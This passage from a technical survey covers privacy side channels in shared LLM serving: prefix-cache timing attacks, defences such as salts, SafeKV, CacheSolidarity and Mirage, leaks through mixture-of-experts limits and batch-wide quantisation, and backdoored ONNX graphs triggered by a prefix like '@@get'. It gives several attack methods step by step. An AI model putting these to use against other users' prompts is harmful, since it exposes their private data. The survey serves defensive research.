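| Anthropic, including its AWS platform and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace within an organisation | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google-managed Google Cloud | One organisation | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| T-Systems, open models | One API key by default; an organisation or all customers on request | Until the server needs the memory |
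| W&B Inference | Possibly all callers, unless the caller sets a salt | Not given |

The audit detected organisation-wide cache sharing at Anthropic, which now sets a narrower boundary. W&B still lets callers share caches by default where the underlying system supports it. It is unclear how Google's Gemini models share caches today. The audit found no caching on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but that result dates from 2024, and Anthropic's rules for Google Cloud apply only to Claude.

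When OpenAI introduced prompt caching in 2024, it always removed cache entries within an hour of their last use. It now keeps them for up to 24 hours, and Microsoft makes 24 hours the default for newer OpenAI models on Azure. A longer lifetime gives anyone inside the sharing boundary more time to probe the cache.

That boundary usually doesn't separate the users of a single application, such as the summarising service that Song and colleagues attacked, because the developer sends all their requests from one account. OpenAI now suggests that developers give each customer a separate `prompt_cache_key` value, partly to prevent customers from probing each other's cache hits. With GPT-5.6 and later models, cache entries also end at message boundaries by default and cover at least 1,024 tokens, so an attacker has to guess a whole message at once instead of working token by token.

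Many services now report cached tokens with each response, so an auditor can often check these promises without measuring response times. The count alone may not be enough, however, because it reflects billing. According to OpenAI, an entry's minimum lifetime determines the price of a request but does not guarantee that the server reuses stored keys and values. An auditor would therefore still need timing to test whether the stored data itself crosses between accounts.

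### What open-source engines do by default

Companies that run their own servers choose who shares a cache, and both major open-source engines share it among all callers by default. In vLLM, requests from any caller can match the same cache entries unless they carry a salt, an extra value that separates otherwise identical prompts. vLLM also has no time limit for entries, according to a user-forum thread, *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*. A prompt could therefore stay in a quiet server's cache for days.

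SGLang keeps a single search tree for all sessions, according to LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *RadixAttention* notes that reuse across requests is automatic, though an operator can turn the tree off. SGLang now serves requests in order of arrival by default. This removes the signal that PromptPeek used, but the difference in response times remains.

A salt works by changing the key under which the engine looks up an entry. In vLLM, where each block's hash includes the previous one, the salt $s$ goes into the first. For a prompt with blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots$, the hashes become

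$$h_1 = H(B_1, s), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1}, B_i) \quad \text{for } i > 1$$

If tenants A and B send the same prompt with different salts, all their hashes differ, and neither tenant can hit the other's cache entries. Requests with the same salt still share cache entries, so a company can give one salt to a whole department.

The contributor dr75 (2025) proposed the feature for vLLM in April to counter timing attacks. SGLang achieves the same effect in its tree. In the code reproduced in *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management*, the salt and the first tokens together form the key that selects a branch, so prompts with different salts start on different branches.

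vLLM's *Security* guide covers network access, authentication and many other risks, but does not mention cache salts or the sharing of prefixes between users, so operators may not know the setting exists. Support for salts depends on the software around the engine. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for distributing requests among engines, passes salts on to vLLM and to NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM. With SGLang, Dynamo guarantees isolation only for certain text-generation set-ups. Requests without a salt still share cached prefixes.

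If customers can choose their own salts, an attacker who learns or guesses another tenant's salt can send it and probe that tenant's cache entries. NVIDIA therefore warns that the gateway, the server that receives customers' requests, must authenticate the tenant identity it passes on as a salt. At T-Systems, a custom salt matches only requests from the same customer's project, so someone outside the project who sends the same salt gets no hits.

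## Defences against cache timing and what they cost

A salt gives each tenant a private prefix cache, so response times no longer reveal which texts other tenants have sent. But the server must then process and store the same text again for every tenant who uses it. Researchers have proposed avoiding this duplication by sharing only text that seems harmless, or by sharing everything and delaying answers to hide the time saved. So far, neither method protects tenants as well as private caches do.

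### Private caches for every tenant

Suppose 100 tenants use prompts that open with the same 2,000 tokens. With a shared cache, the server runs prefill on those tokens once and stores one copy. With private caches, it repeats this for each tenant, processing and storing 200,000 tokens. At the prefill rate Cloudflare measured for GLM 5.2, prefill takes about 20 seconds in total instead of 0.2. At OPT-13B's 800 KB per token, the copies take up 160 GB instead of 1.6 GB, though newer models need much less memory per token.

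Private caches still save most of the work when each tenant sends many requests. The table shows how many tokens of the opening the server must process before the cache entries expire.

| | One request per tenant | 50 requests per tenant |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | 200,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Private caches | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Shared cache | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If each customer sends 50 requests, private caches avoid 98% of the prefill and a shared cache avoids 99.98%. If each customer sends only one request, private caches avoid none of it.

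Yan and Zhang derive the effect on a server's capacity. Let $w$ be the GPU work for an average request when tenants share a cache, $p$ the work of computing the shared opening, and $h$ the fraction of requests that would reuse another tenant's copy. Then

$$\frac{\text{capacity with a shared cache}}{\text{capacity with private caches}} = 1 + \frac{h\,p}{w}$$

The ratio stays near 1 if tenants have little text in common, which makes $h$ small, or if the shared text is short compared with the rest of the work. In a test with Llama-3-8B, the ratio was about 1.6.

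Spare capacity also keeps the slowdown from private caches small. When 64 tenants used the same prompt opening and sent eight requests per second in total, the median time to first token was 86 milliseconds with a shared cache and 88 with private ones. At 16 requests per second, close to the server's limit, the median was 542 milliseconds with a shared cache and 1,858 with private ones.

The overlap between tenants' prompts varies widely. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured cache reuse in three collections of prompts. In one, a set of multi-turn chats, 31% of the cache could be reused within one user's requests and 9% between users, so private caches would keep most of the benefit of reuse. In another, a set of task prompts, the figures were 0% and 63%, so private caches would lose all of the benefit.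 On workloads with realistic overlap, private caches raised the time to first token by 2% to 9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Private caches separate only the parties that have different salts. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, point out that resellers and applications often serve many people through one account. They recommend that whichever layer knows the real boundary between users pass it down to the engine as a salt. Even then, private caches fall short of noninterference. They hide which text a tenant sent, but the queue that tenants share can still reveal that the tenant sent something.

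### Sharing only what seems harmless

An operator can safely share text that it wrote itself and doesn't consider secret. Addagada's KVGov system can apply a tenant's salt from the point where a request departs from a shared template, so all tenants can reuse the template's cache entries and the rest stays private. Nobody has to judge whether the customers' text is secret. However, an attacker can still find out whether someone has used a particular template recently, and can try to guess any secret that the operator mistakenly leaves in the shared part.

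This simple rule may capture most of the savings. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CACHEPRUNE*, found that users wrote only 8.8% of the text in a collection of prompts for answering questions from retrieved documents. Instructions and retrieved passages made up the rest. Sharing retrieved passages carries its own risk, because the system selects them based on the user's private question.

SafeKV, the system that Chu and colleagues built into SGLang, also shares customers' own text if it appears to contain nothing private. Every new cache entry starts out private to its creator and becomes shareable only if its text passes a series of checks. Pattern rules search for items such as email addresses, a small language model checks for what the rules miss, and the main model classifies text when the small model's result is uncertain. The rules take about 0.1 milliseconds and the small model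 about 120, but customers don't wait for either because the text stays private until the checks are complete.

In multi-turn chats, private caches raised the time to first token by 50% on one large model and 118% on another. SafeKV reduced these increases to 12% and 34%. Pennas and colleagues wrote their own version of SafeKV because the original code was not public, and found it slower when the small checking model ran on the same GPU as the main one. In that setup, a check took about two seconds, and the checking model occupied 2.6 GB that could have held cache entries.

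If SafeKV misses a secret, every tenant can test guesses against it. In tests by Pennas and colleagues, SafeKV missed secrets in about 3% of prompts, such as one where a user mentioned picking up insulin every week. Chu and colleagues calculate the overall risk by multiplying the miss rates of the three checks. But the main model checks only the cases that the small model classifies with low confidence, so it cannot correct a mistake the small model makes with high confidence.

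As a fallback, SafeKV monitors the ratio of different users to cache hits and makes an entry private again if the pattern looks suspicious. The paper describes the trigger as an unusually high ratio in one place and an unusually low one in another. The monitor stopped repeated probing in the paper's experiment, but it cannot stop the first hit, which may be enough to confirm a guess.

CachePrune applies the same kind of judgement to individual tokens. A normal prefix cache must stop sharing at the first secret, because a match on any later text would confirm the secret as well. CachePrune cuts the secrets out and stores the remaining stretches of at least 128 tokens, which it can reuse anywhere in a later prompt. Finding them takes about 8 milliseconds per request. CachePrune returned answers up to 4.5 times faster than a server that reuses nothing, even within one user's requests. The speedup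 would probably have been smaller against a server that gives each user a private cache.

An attacker who could see which stretches the server reused recovered none of the marked tokens directly. By guessing from the surrounding text, the attacker recovered the exact wording of 0.5% to 3.2% of them and the meaning of 4% to 9.5%, depending on the dataset. As in SafeKV, a secret that the detector fails to mark is exposed directly.

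Reuse may also open a storage channel that these tests do not cover. A token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so a reused stretch of text that originally followed a secret carries some trace of that secret into the next customer's computation. CachePrune selects stretches that depend little on earlier text and recomputes about a quarter of their tokens, mainly to preserve answer quality. This should weaken the trace, but Wu and colleagues tested only attackers who see whether reuse happened, not attackers who study the answers.

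CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses cached text, regardless of what the text means. Each cache entry records its owner. When a different user hits the entry, the system serves the hit and then flags the entry. After that, any user who reaches the flagged entry can reuse only their own entries beyond it. Suppose Alice's prompt consists of a common template followed by her diagnosis, and Bob later uses the same template. The last entry of the template is now flagged. An attacker who sends the template with a guess at Alice's diagnosis gets a cache hit for the template and a miss for the guess, whether or not the guess is right.

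The checks add 0.007 milliseconds to each request and 32 bytes to each cache entry. Average times to first token stayed within 5% to 10% of those with full sharing. Part of that gap comes from harmless text that the system isolated because two users happened to share it.

Pennas and colleagues prove a form of noninterference with two exceptions. A secret in the first cache entry has no protection because no earlier entry can carry a flag. A correct guess also succeeds if the attacker is the first other user to reach the text. In their simulated attacks on real prompts, these exceptions left about 4% of prompts with secrets exposed. The second exception matters more for known documents because an attacker can test for one with a single request.

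The proof also compares only cache states with the same flags. Sun and Xiao used the flags as a signal, since a flag's position can reveal that a victim has reused some text. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of doing so when it isn't. Guessing scores 0, a perfect test scores 1, and reading the flags scored about 0.97.

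### Hiding the time saved: Mirage

Yan and Zhang's Mirage keeps one shared cache and hides hits by delaying answers. An attacker who extracts an unknown text piece by piece must try many different continuations of the same prefix, so Mirage counts these continuations and starts the delays when there are too many.

For each private prefix, Mirage keeps a separate score $S$ for every logged-in user. A continuation that it hasn't seen before adds 1, and an exact repeat adds nothing. The score also decays by 0.5% per second, so when a new continuation arrives $t$ seconds after the previous request,

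$$S_{\text{new}} = 0.995^{t}\, S_{\text{old}} + 1$$

Mirage delays answers while the score is above 1. The first continuation brings the score to exactly 1 and passes without delay. A second one ten seconds later brings it to 1.95, and delays begin. A score of 2 takes 138 seconds without requests to fall back to 1. Wrong guesses count as much as right ones, and Mirage stores the scores outside the GPU, so an attacker can't reset them by flushing the cache.

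When delays are on, the model still uses the cached keys and values at full speed, and the gateway holds back its output. If the first token is ready after $t_{\text{actual}}$ and the target is $\tau$, the gateway delays every token of the answer by

$$\Delta = \max(0,\ \tau - t_{\text{actual}})$$

Suppose the tokens of an answer are ready after 150, 180 and 210 milliseconds, and the target is 418. The customer receives them after 418, 448 and 478 milliseconds, with their usual spacing. If the gateway held back only the first token, the others would arrive in a burst with it, which would reveal the delay.

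Mirage sets the target at the 97th percentile of recent cache-miss times plus a 20% safety margin, adjusted for prompt length. It delays real misses to the same target, so hits and most misses look alike. Yan and Zhang also tried copying the full range of miss times, which reduced the average delay from 35 milliseconds to 10. However, a classifier could then still tell hits from misses with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.53 under Mirage's normal target. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random hit above a random miss, so 0.5 is chance.

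An attacker who sends several guesses at once could also identify the correct one from the order of the answers, which is how PromptPeek works. Mirage therefore holds these answers until the group is complete, then releases them in random order.

Yan and Zhang tested three attacks on 500 medical prompts built from public data. The first two come from Song and colleagues and from Zheng and colleagues. The third, OptiLeak, is newer and, like PromptPeek, uses the order of answers. The table shows success rates when the attacker had up to 10,000 guesses.

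| Model | Attack | No defence | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 14B | Song and colleagues | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| | Zheng and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.4% |
| | OptiLeak | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | Song and colleagues | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| | Zheng and colleagues | 34.2% | 0.4% |
| | OptiLeak | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | Song and colleagues | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| | Zheng and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% |
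| | OptiLeak | 67.6% | 0.0% |

Private caches did about equally well, with attacks succeeding at most 1% of the time, but Mirage is faster. On Llama 3 with Mirage, a single legitimate request for a private prefix took 150 milliseconds, the same as without a defence, and rose to 418 milliseconds only during an attack. Tracking 10,000 private prefixes takes about 35 MiB of ordinary memory and no GPU memory.

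The test of legitimate use favoured Mirage because it consisted of a single query. Each new message in a conversation also counts as a new continuation, so under the published rule a doctor who asks two different questions about the same patient record in quick succession would face delays too.

### What the proof covers

The proof behind the "provable defense" in the Mirage paper's title gives a lower bound on the number of probes an attacker needs. If the attacker's uncertainty about the secret is $H$ bits and each probe reveals at most $C$ bits, recovering the secret almost without error takes at least $H/C$ probes. For an eight-digit account number, $H = \log_2 10^8 \approx 26.6$ bits, so if each probe reveals at most one bit (a hit or a miss), the attacker needs at least 27 probes.

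Mirage lowers $C$. Let $N_1$ be the number of probes it answers without delay, and $\delta$ the remaining statistical gap between delayed hits and delayed misses. The bound becomes

$$k \geq N_1 + \frac{H - N_1}{\delta}$$

With one undelayed probe and $\delta = 0.06$, the figure Yan and Zhang report, the minimum number of probes needed to recover the account number rises from 27 to about 430. At 5,000 requests per minute, an attacker can send that many in about five seconds, and the bound only rules out attacks faster than that. Trying account numbers one by one would take far more probes, so the number may be safe in practice, but the proof does not show this.

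The bound also depends on $\delta$, which is measured by testing whether a classifier can separate hits from misses. If one classifier fails, a better one might succeed, as Yan and Zhang acknowledge. Their figure of 0.06 comes from the smallest model, where timing attacks were weakest to begin with. On the 14-billion-parameter model, classifiers that used the timing of the whole answer reached an AUC of up to 0.63. Converting 0.63 in the same way gives a gap of 0.26 and a minimum of about 100 probes for the account number.

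Mirage doesn't hide the first probe. Yan and Zhang argue that one guess reveals little about a secret with many possible values. That is true of an account number, but a single undelayed probe can reveal whether somebody has uploaded a particular merger filing, because the answer is only yes or no. An operator can set Mirage to delay the first request too, but then every request for a private prefix is slow. In the test on Llama 3, an ordinary request took 417 milliseconds instead of 150.

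Scoring each user separately leaves another gap. Mirage pools anonymous traffic under one score, but an attacker with 100 registered accounts would get 100 undelayed probes. A single score for everyone would prevent this, but in Yan and Zhang's test it also delayed 93% of legitimate requests when many users asked different questions about the same text.

A patient attacker can wait between probes for the score to decay. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, this succeeded in 76.5% of trials. Yan and Zhang consider the strategy unrealistic because the cached text would disappear during the long waits, but how long text stays cached depends on the provider. If an entry survives for 24 hours, as some commercial services now allow, an attacker who needs a few minutes per probe can make several hundred probes.

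### The saved time reaches other requests

Mirage frees the GPU for other work while it delays an answer. Sun and Xiao show that this freed time can reveal a cache hit. Engines process a limited number of tokens per step and never sit idle while requests are waiting, so a cache hit lets every request behind it in the queue start earlier. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

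An attacker can exploit this by placing other requests, called listeners, behind a guess. Suppose the engine processes 2,048 tokens per step. The attacker first sends a long request to keep the engine busy, then a guess of 256 candidate tokens followed by 100 random tokens, then a listener of 1,948 tokens. If the candidate text is in the cache, the engine has 100 + 1,948 = 2,048 tokens left to process, which exactly fill one step. If it isn't, there are 2,304 tokens, so the last 256 have to wait for another step and the listener's answer arrives about 150 milliseconds later.

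The attacker doesn't need the response to the guess, so delaying it doesn't help. With four requests on an idle server, this attack had an advantage of about 0.99, even for a cached text of only 16 tokens. Timing the response to the guess gave an advantage of 0.07 for a text that short.

On a busy server, the attacker needs more listener requests, placed before and after the guess, and counts the steps in which they finish. Sun and Xiao replayed recorded Microsoft Azure traffic on one server at up to half its capacity. Using bursts of 20 to 176 requests, they detected texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. The attack weakened when other requests entered the queue during the burst, when the victim's text had left the cache, or when a router spread requests over several servers regardless of what each had cached. Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, and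 their attack detects known text but doesn't reconstruct unknown text.

Researchers tested an idealised defence that makes the answer to an attacker's guess look exactly like a cache miss and leaves scheduling unchanged. Applying the result to Mirage is an inference, but a strong one, because Mirage also leaves scheduling unchanged and offers the freed GPU time as its main benefit. Mirage's proof remains correct for the timing of the answer to the guess, but it leaves out something else that attackers can observe.

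Adding random delays to every answer helps little unless the delays are long. KVGov's delays, which have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, still left the listeners an advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required an average delay of 9 to 16 times the time shift, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer.

### Bounded leakage and the limits of hiding

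Noninterference allows no leakage. Bounded-leakage methods allow up to a stated amount, which can reduce overhead but makes the guarantee harder to interpret. For example, a one-bit limit still protects most of an eight-digit account number, but not the answer to a yes-or-no question.

The approach goes back to predictive mitigation, which Askarov, Zhang and Myers introduced in 2010. The system releases outputs on a schedule that it predicts from public information. An output that isn't ready in time breaks the schedule and leaks some information, so the system switches to a slower schedule to make misses rarer. The number of missed deadlines limits the total leakage. Sun and Xiao applied the method to their recorded timings. At its most cautious setting, it kept the advantage for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens below 0.1 on an idle server. But answers arrived 10 to 12 milliseconds later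 on average than with private caches, so customers gained nothing from sharing a cache.

Sun and Xiao prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose that an attacker's advantage in detecting any one account's use of a text is at most $\varepsilon$, and that $k$ other accounts have used the text. If a customer's waiting time can vary by at most $R$ seconds, sharing that text can reduce the customer's average wait by at most

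$$R\,k\,\varepsilon$$

For example, let $R$ be one second and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. If one other account has used the text, the customer can gain at most 10 milliseconds on average. If 100 accounts have used it, the bound rises to one second and no longer limits the gain. The theorem therefore restricts sharing most for rare texts, which are the most revealing. With $\varepsilon = 0$, customers gain nothing from each other's text, however popular it is.

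The theorem assumes that customers stay within rate limits, that the lengths of the victim's answers are fixed, and that the victim's later requests don't depend on what those answers say. Without the last two assumptions, the victim's own behaviour could reveal the text even with private caches.

The provider can still benefit from sharing without any leakage. Sun and Xiao describe a server that simulates a second scheduler in which no customer can hit another's cache entries. The real engine skips the cached work but waits for the simulated one before it releases any output. Customers see the same timing as with private caches, and the provider gains idle GPU time, which it can use to save energy, for example.

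The proof for this design covers a single server. It assumes exact timers and GPU code that gives each request the same answer whatever else is in the batch. vLLM 0.26 lacks such code. The provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so on a busy server it must add a small safety pause to every step that might contain a hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that these pauses use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how precisely the provider can predict step times.

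The table compares the strategies. The measured costs come from different models and workloads, so they show rough sizes, not a ranking.

| Strategy | Leakage that remains | Latency cost | Memory cost | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private caches | Other tenants' load; users who share a salt | 2% to 46% more time to first token in most tests, but over three times as much near capacity | A copy of shared text for each tenant | The identity behind each salt |
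| Shared templates, as in KVGov | Whether someone used a template | Recomputing everything after the template for each tenant | A copy of that text for each tenant | The boundary of the template |
| SafeKV | Missed secrets; use of any text judged harmless | 12% and 34% more time to first token on two large models | Private copies, and 2.6 GB if the checking model shares the GPU | The privacy checks and the monitor |
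| CachePrune | Missed secrets; guesses from surrounding text; possible traces in reused keys and values | About 8 ms to find reusable text | Stored stretches and their index | The privacy detector |
| CacheSolidarity | The first correct guess; secrets in the first entry; the flags | Within 5% to 10% of full sharing | 32 bytes per entry, and separate copies after a flag | The recorded owner of each entry |
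| Mirage | The first probe; a measured gap after that; probably the time saved for other requests | None for a first request; 150 ms became 418 ms under attack | About 35 MiB per 10,000 prefixes | The choice of private prefixes, the estimate of miss times and user identities |
| Simulated second scheduler | None, under the stated assumptions | That of private caches, plus safety pauses | Cache space managed as if caches were private | Step-time limits, exact timers and GPU code unaffected by batching |

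## When requests in the same batch affect one another

Private caches stop tenants from reusing each other's text, but the GPU still runs requests from many tenants through the model together. In principle this is harmless. Each layer arranges the batch's tokens as rows of a matrix and multiplies every row by the same weights $W$:

$$y_i = x_i W$$

When a layer multiplies the batch by its weights, row $i$ of the result depends only on row $i$ of the input. Normalisation also works within a row, and attention uses only the keys and values of the request's own tokens. If every operation worked like this, a tenant's answer would not depend on the other requests in the batch.

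Several techniques for saving time or memory make a request's results depend on the rest of its batch, and each can create a storage channel. Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many of the batch's tokens each expert can process. Some compression methods calculate a single scaling factor from the values of all requests in the batch. In most GPU kernels, the order of additions depends on the batch size, which changes the rounding.

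### Limited places in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores every token for each expert. Most models use token choice, where each token goes to the few experts with its highest scores. With expert choice, the router instead fills each expert with the $K$ tokens in the batch that score highest for it:

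$$K = \frac{B\,L\,\gamma}{N}$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences in the batch, $L$ their length, $N$ the number of experts and $\gamma$ the average number of experts per token. With 32 sequences of 40 tokens, eight experts and $\gamma = 1$, each expert processes at most 160 of the 1,280 tokens. Tokens beyond that limit skip the expert, so whether a token reaches it depends on other tenants' tokens. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a toy experiment that an attacker's queries could change other users' answers through such limits.

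The same limit can reveal a victim's text. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovers the text one token at a time. The attacker sends the part of the message already recovered, followed by a guess at the next token, along with other texts that fill an expert until one place is left. If the guess is wrong, its score differs from that of the victim's token, and their order in the batch doesn't affect which ranks higher. If the guess is right, the scores are equal, and the sorting code gives the last place to whichever comes first. The attacker sends the batch twice, first with the guess before the victim's message and then with it after. A right guess reaches the expert only the first time, so the attacker's own output differs between the two runs.

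An attacker who already has a candidate for the whole message can confirm it with two queries. Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 unknown messages completely, using about 100 queries to the target model per token on average. Each message was a common English word of up to 11 characters, and each token was one of 27 characters. They used the first two layers of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, which they modified to use expert choice routing and to round some values so that ties were more likely.

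The attacker also needs a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and the victim's message in the same batch as each query. Interpreting the output requires more work on the local copy, because a token can take up to $2^{DN}$ routes through $D$ layers of $N$ experts. The test model has up to 65,536 routes, but a model with 32 such layers would have up to $2^{256}$. Yona and colleagues suggest several ways to make the search more efficient, but they consider the attack currently infeasible against real systems.

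It also doesn't apply to most current models. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes token choice, in which each token chooses its own experts, as the de facto standard in modern language models. If no expert has a capacity limit, other customers' tokens don't affect that choice.

However, some recent methods for speeding up token-choice models make routing depend on the batch again. Each token uses only a few experts, but the GPU has to load every expert that any token in the batch needs. *XShare* (2026) found that a batch of 32 tokens needed 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 needed 95%, so it selects experts for the batch as a whole. *BASE* (2026) limits the number of experts the GPU loads for each batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) guarantees each token its best few experts and adds others that the GPU is already loading for the batch. Under such a rule,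 a tenant's token might use expert 5 only when another tenant's token needs it. The tie-breaking attack would not carry over directly, but the tenant's output would again contain information about the rest of the batch.

### One scale for the whole batch

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computing time. Weights don't change between requests, so an operator can quantise them in advance. The numbers that the model computes from a prompt, called activations, are different each time, and dynamic quantisation chooses a scale for them while the model runs. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, give the usual formulas for turning activations $X$ into whole numbers from 0 to 255:

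$$\alpha = \frac{\max(X) - \min(X)}{255}, \qquad \beta = -\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{\min(X)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad X_q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{X}{\alpha} + \beta\right)$$

The software clips any result outside the range and recovers approximate values as $\alpha(X_q - \beta)$. The minimum and maximum can come from one token's row or from the entire batch.

Suppose an attacker's row is (0, 0.41, 2.55) and the victim's is either (0, 3.00, 7.65) or (0, 3.00, 10.20). Every row's minimum is zero, so $\beta = 0$. The attacker's scale is 2.55/255 = 0.01 if each row has its own, but if the batch shares a single scale, the victim's largest number determines it.

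| Scale | Victim's largest number | $\alpha$ for the attacker's row | Attacker's row after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per row | 7.65 or 10.20 | 0.01 | (0, 0.41, 2.55) |
| Whole batch | 7.65 | 0.03 | (0, 0.42, 2.55) |
| Whole batch | 10.20 | 0.04 | (0, 0.40, 2.56) |

In the last two rows, the attacker sends the same input but receives different numbers. Such a difference arises separately in every layer that uses this kind of scale, so the combined effect on the final output can serve as a fingerprint of the victim's token.

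Foerster and colleagues used this fingerprint to recover text. While the attacker's and victim's sequences share a batch during decode, the attacker records the probability of the most likely next token in their own sequence. The attacker then runs the same sequence on a local copy of the model beside each plausible victim token until the recorded probability reappears. Unlike an attacker who times a cache, this one can test any number of guesses offline, and the victim has to send the request only once.

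The experiments used batches of two requests and three small models, with 1 million, 70 million and 135 million parameters. In the runs that finished within four hours, the attack identified 99.6% to 100% of tokens. On encyclopedia text, 96 of 100 runs finished for the 70-million-parameter model, and the attack tried about 1,300 candidates per token on average. For the 135-million-parameter model, 88 of 100 runs finished, and the average was about 1,000. The first token needed several thousand candidates because there was no earlier text to narrow the search.

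A commercial service would be much harder to attack. The local test has to reproduce everything the victim's request contained up to that point. In a real chat, that includes a prompt the attacker would already have to know. In a large batch, a token that sets neither the minimum nor the maximum in any layer leaves no trace. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the attacker could fill every place but one with copies of a single request, but on a busy server other tenants would take some of those places. The attack also relies on matches to within one millionth, and outputs vary for other reasons. When the researchers sent the same short prompt 20 times through OpenRouter, a relay service, the probabilities changed from run to run.

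Operators can close this channel with little or no loss of accuracy or speed by computing a separate scale for each token. Per-token scales are usually more accurate than whole-batch scales, and they can be faster because the GPU doesn't have to search the whole batch for its extremes. Fixed scales calculated in advance also prevent the leak. Many language-model engines already use per-token scales, but Foerster and colleagues found whole-batch scales as the default in vLLM's online mode for FP8 (an 8-bit number format) and in functions of the general frameworks PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, and as an option in SGLang.

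vLLM's current documentation, *Online Quantization*, still lists a mode with one activation scale per tensor (the whole array of numbers). On some GPUs, including Nvidia's Hopper generation, ordinary linear layers in this mode use per-token scales instead, for speed. The documentation doesn't extend this exception to expert layers. Operators who want to be sure that requests don't share a scale can choose a mode that computes scales over small blocks within each row.

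### Moving data between users with a tampered model

Someone who can edit a model before an operator deploys it can deliberately mix users' data, which whole-batch scales do by accident. Developers often distribute a model as a graph of operations, for instance in the open ONNX format. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds a few operations to such a graph to copy numbers from one user's place in the batch to another's.

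In their example, the new operations add up the keys stored for the beginning of the attacker's prompt and compare the sum with a secret constant. The two match if the prompt begins with a trigger such as "@@get". The graph then copies the victim's scores for the next token into the attacker's place, so the attacker receives the victim's answer. A variant replaces the victim's answer with the attacker's. Together the two attacks need 19 operations in a graph of more than 4,000, and add 8 KB to a 5.7 GB model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model appears to work normally.

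Copying an answer doesn't reveal the victim's prompt, so a third attack changes the model's internal numbers to make it repeat the prompt before answering. With the best choice of layer, this worked for 88% to 100% of test prompts on three models, compared with 5% to 8% without the change.

None of these attacks breaks memory safety, because the graph only copies valid numbers within an array that belongs to the program. But the attacker has to get the altered file into the operator's system and usually can't choose whose requests share the batch. Küchler and colleagues see the main risk in third parties who convert models to other formats or publish modified versions on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face.

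### Proving that a graph keeps users apart

Their defence checks the graph before deployment, using labels that show which user's data could have influenced each number:

1. The operator fixes the shapes of all inputs. The checker labels every element of the first user's input 1, every element of the second user's input 2, and so on. The model's weights get a neutral label.
2. The checker goes through the graph and calculates labels for the result of each operation. An operation on a single number keeps its label. Adding two numbers combines their labels, and a matrix product or a maximum combines the labels of everything that goes into it. If an operation only rearranges data, the labels move with the data.
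3. At the end, the checker compares the labels on each output with the user who will receive it. It accepts the graph only if no output carries another user's label.

Keeping a full list of users for every number would take too much memory, so the checker stores only the lowest and the highest label. It combines two pairs by the rule

$$(a, b) \star (c, d) = (\min(a, c),\ \max(b, d))$$

A pair such as (1, 1) means only user 1 could have influenced the number, while (1, 2) means more than one user could have. Later operations cannot turn (1, 2) back into (1, 1). Combining any pair with the neutral label, $(+\infty, -\infty)$, leaves that pair unchanged.

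The following table applies this to user 1's row in the quantisation example.

| Step | A scale for each row | One scale for the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Minimum, maximum and scale | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Quantised row | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Result after multiplying by the weights | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Verdict | Accept, if user 2's row is also clean | Reject |

The checker doesn't need the actual numbers in a batch. It would reject the whole-batch version even if user 1's own row set the scale, because a different input from user 2 could change the scale. It would also reject the backdoor even if the trigger never appeared, because one of the backdoor's operations can write user 2's data into user 1's output.

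If every rule accounts for all the inputs that could affect a result, an output labelled (1, 1) depends only on user 1's input and the weights, so changing user 2's input cannot alter it. If this holds for every user, the graph satisfies noninterference for the contents of requests.

Küchler and colleagues collected 1,680 model files in ONNX format from 519 collections on Hugging Face. They proved 361 free of leaks within a batch and found leaks in 269, all caused by one operation, DynamicQuantizeLinear, which computes one scale over the entire batch, as in the example. These leaks were unintended and may be difficult to exploit. The remaining 1,050 files got neither verdict. To check a file, the tool has to determine all its array sizes, identify which dimension separates the users, and have a rule for every operation in the graph. Each analysis took less than 30 minutes.

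A proof applies only to the input shapes that the checker examined. Because a backdoor could be designed to activate only at a particular prompt length, operators have to check every shape they use, which is difficult for an engine whose batch changes at each step. The checker also can't yet analyse models whose operations are determined while they run.

The proof also assumes that the software around the graph works correctly. The server has to send each answer to the right user, the compiler has to translate the graph faithfully, and the KV cache must not leak. The proof therefore does not cover uncleared GPU memory or the Workers AI incident, in which the model performed its normal operations on pages that held other customers' data. It does not cover response times either, so a graph that passes could still run on a server whose shared prefix cache leaks information through timing.

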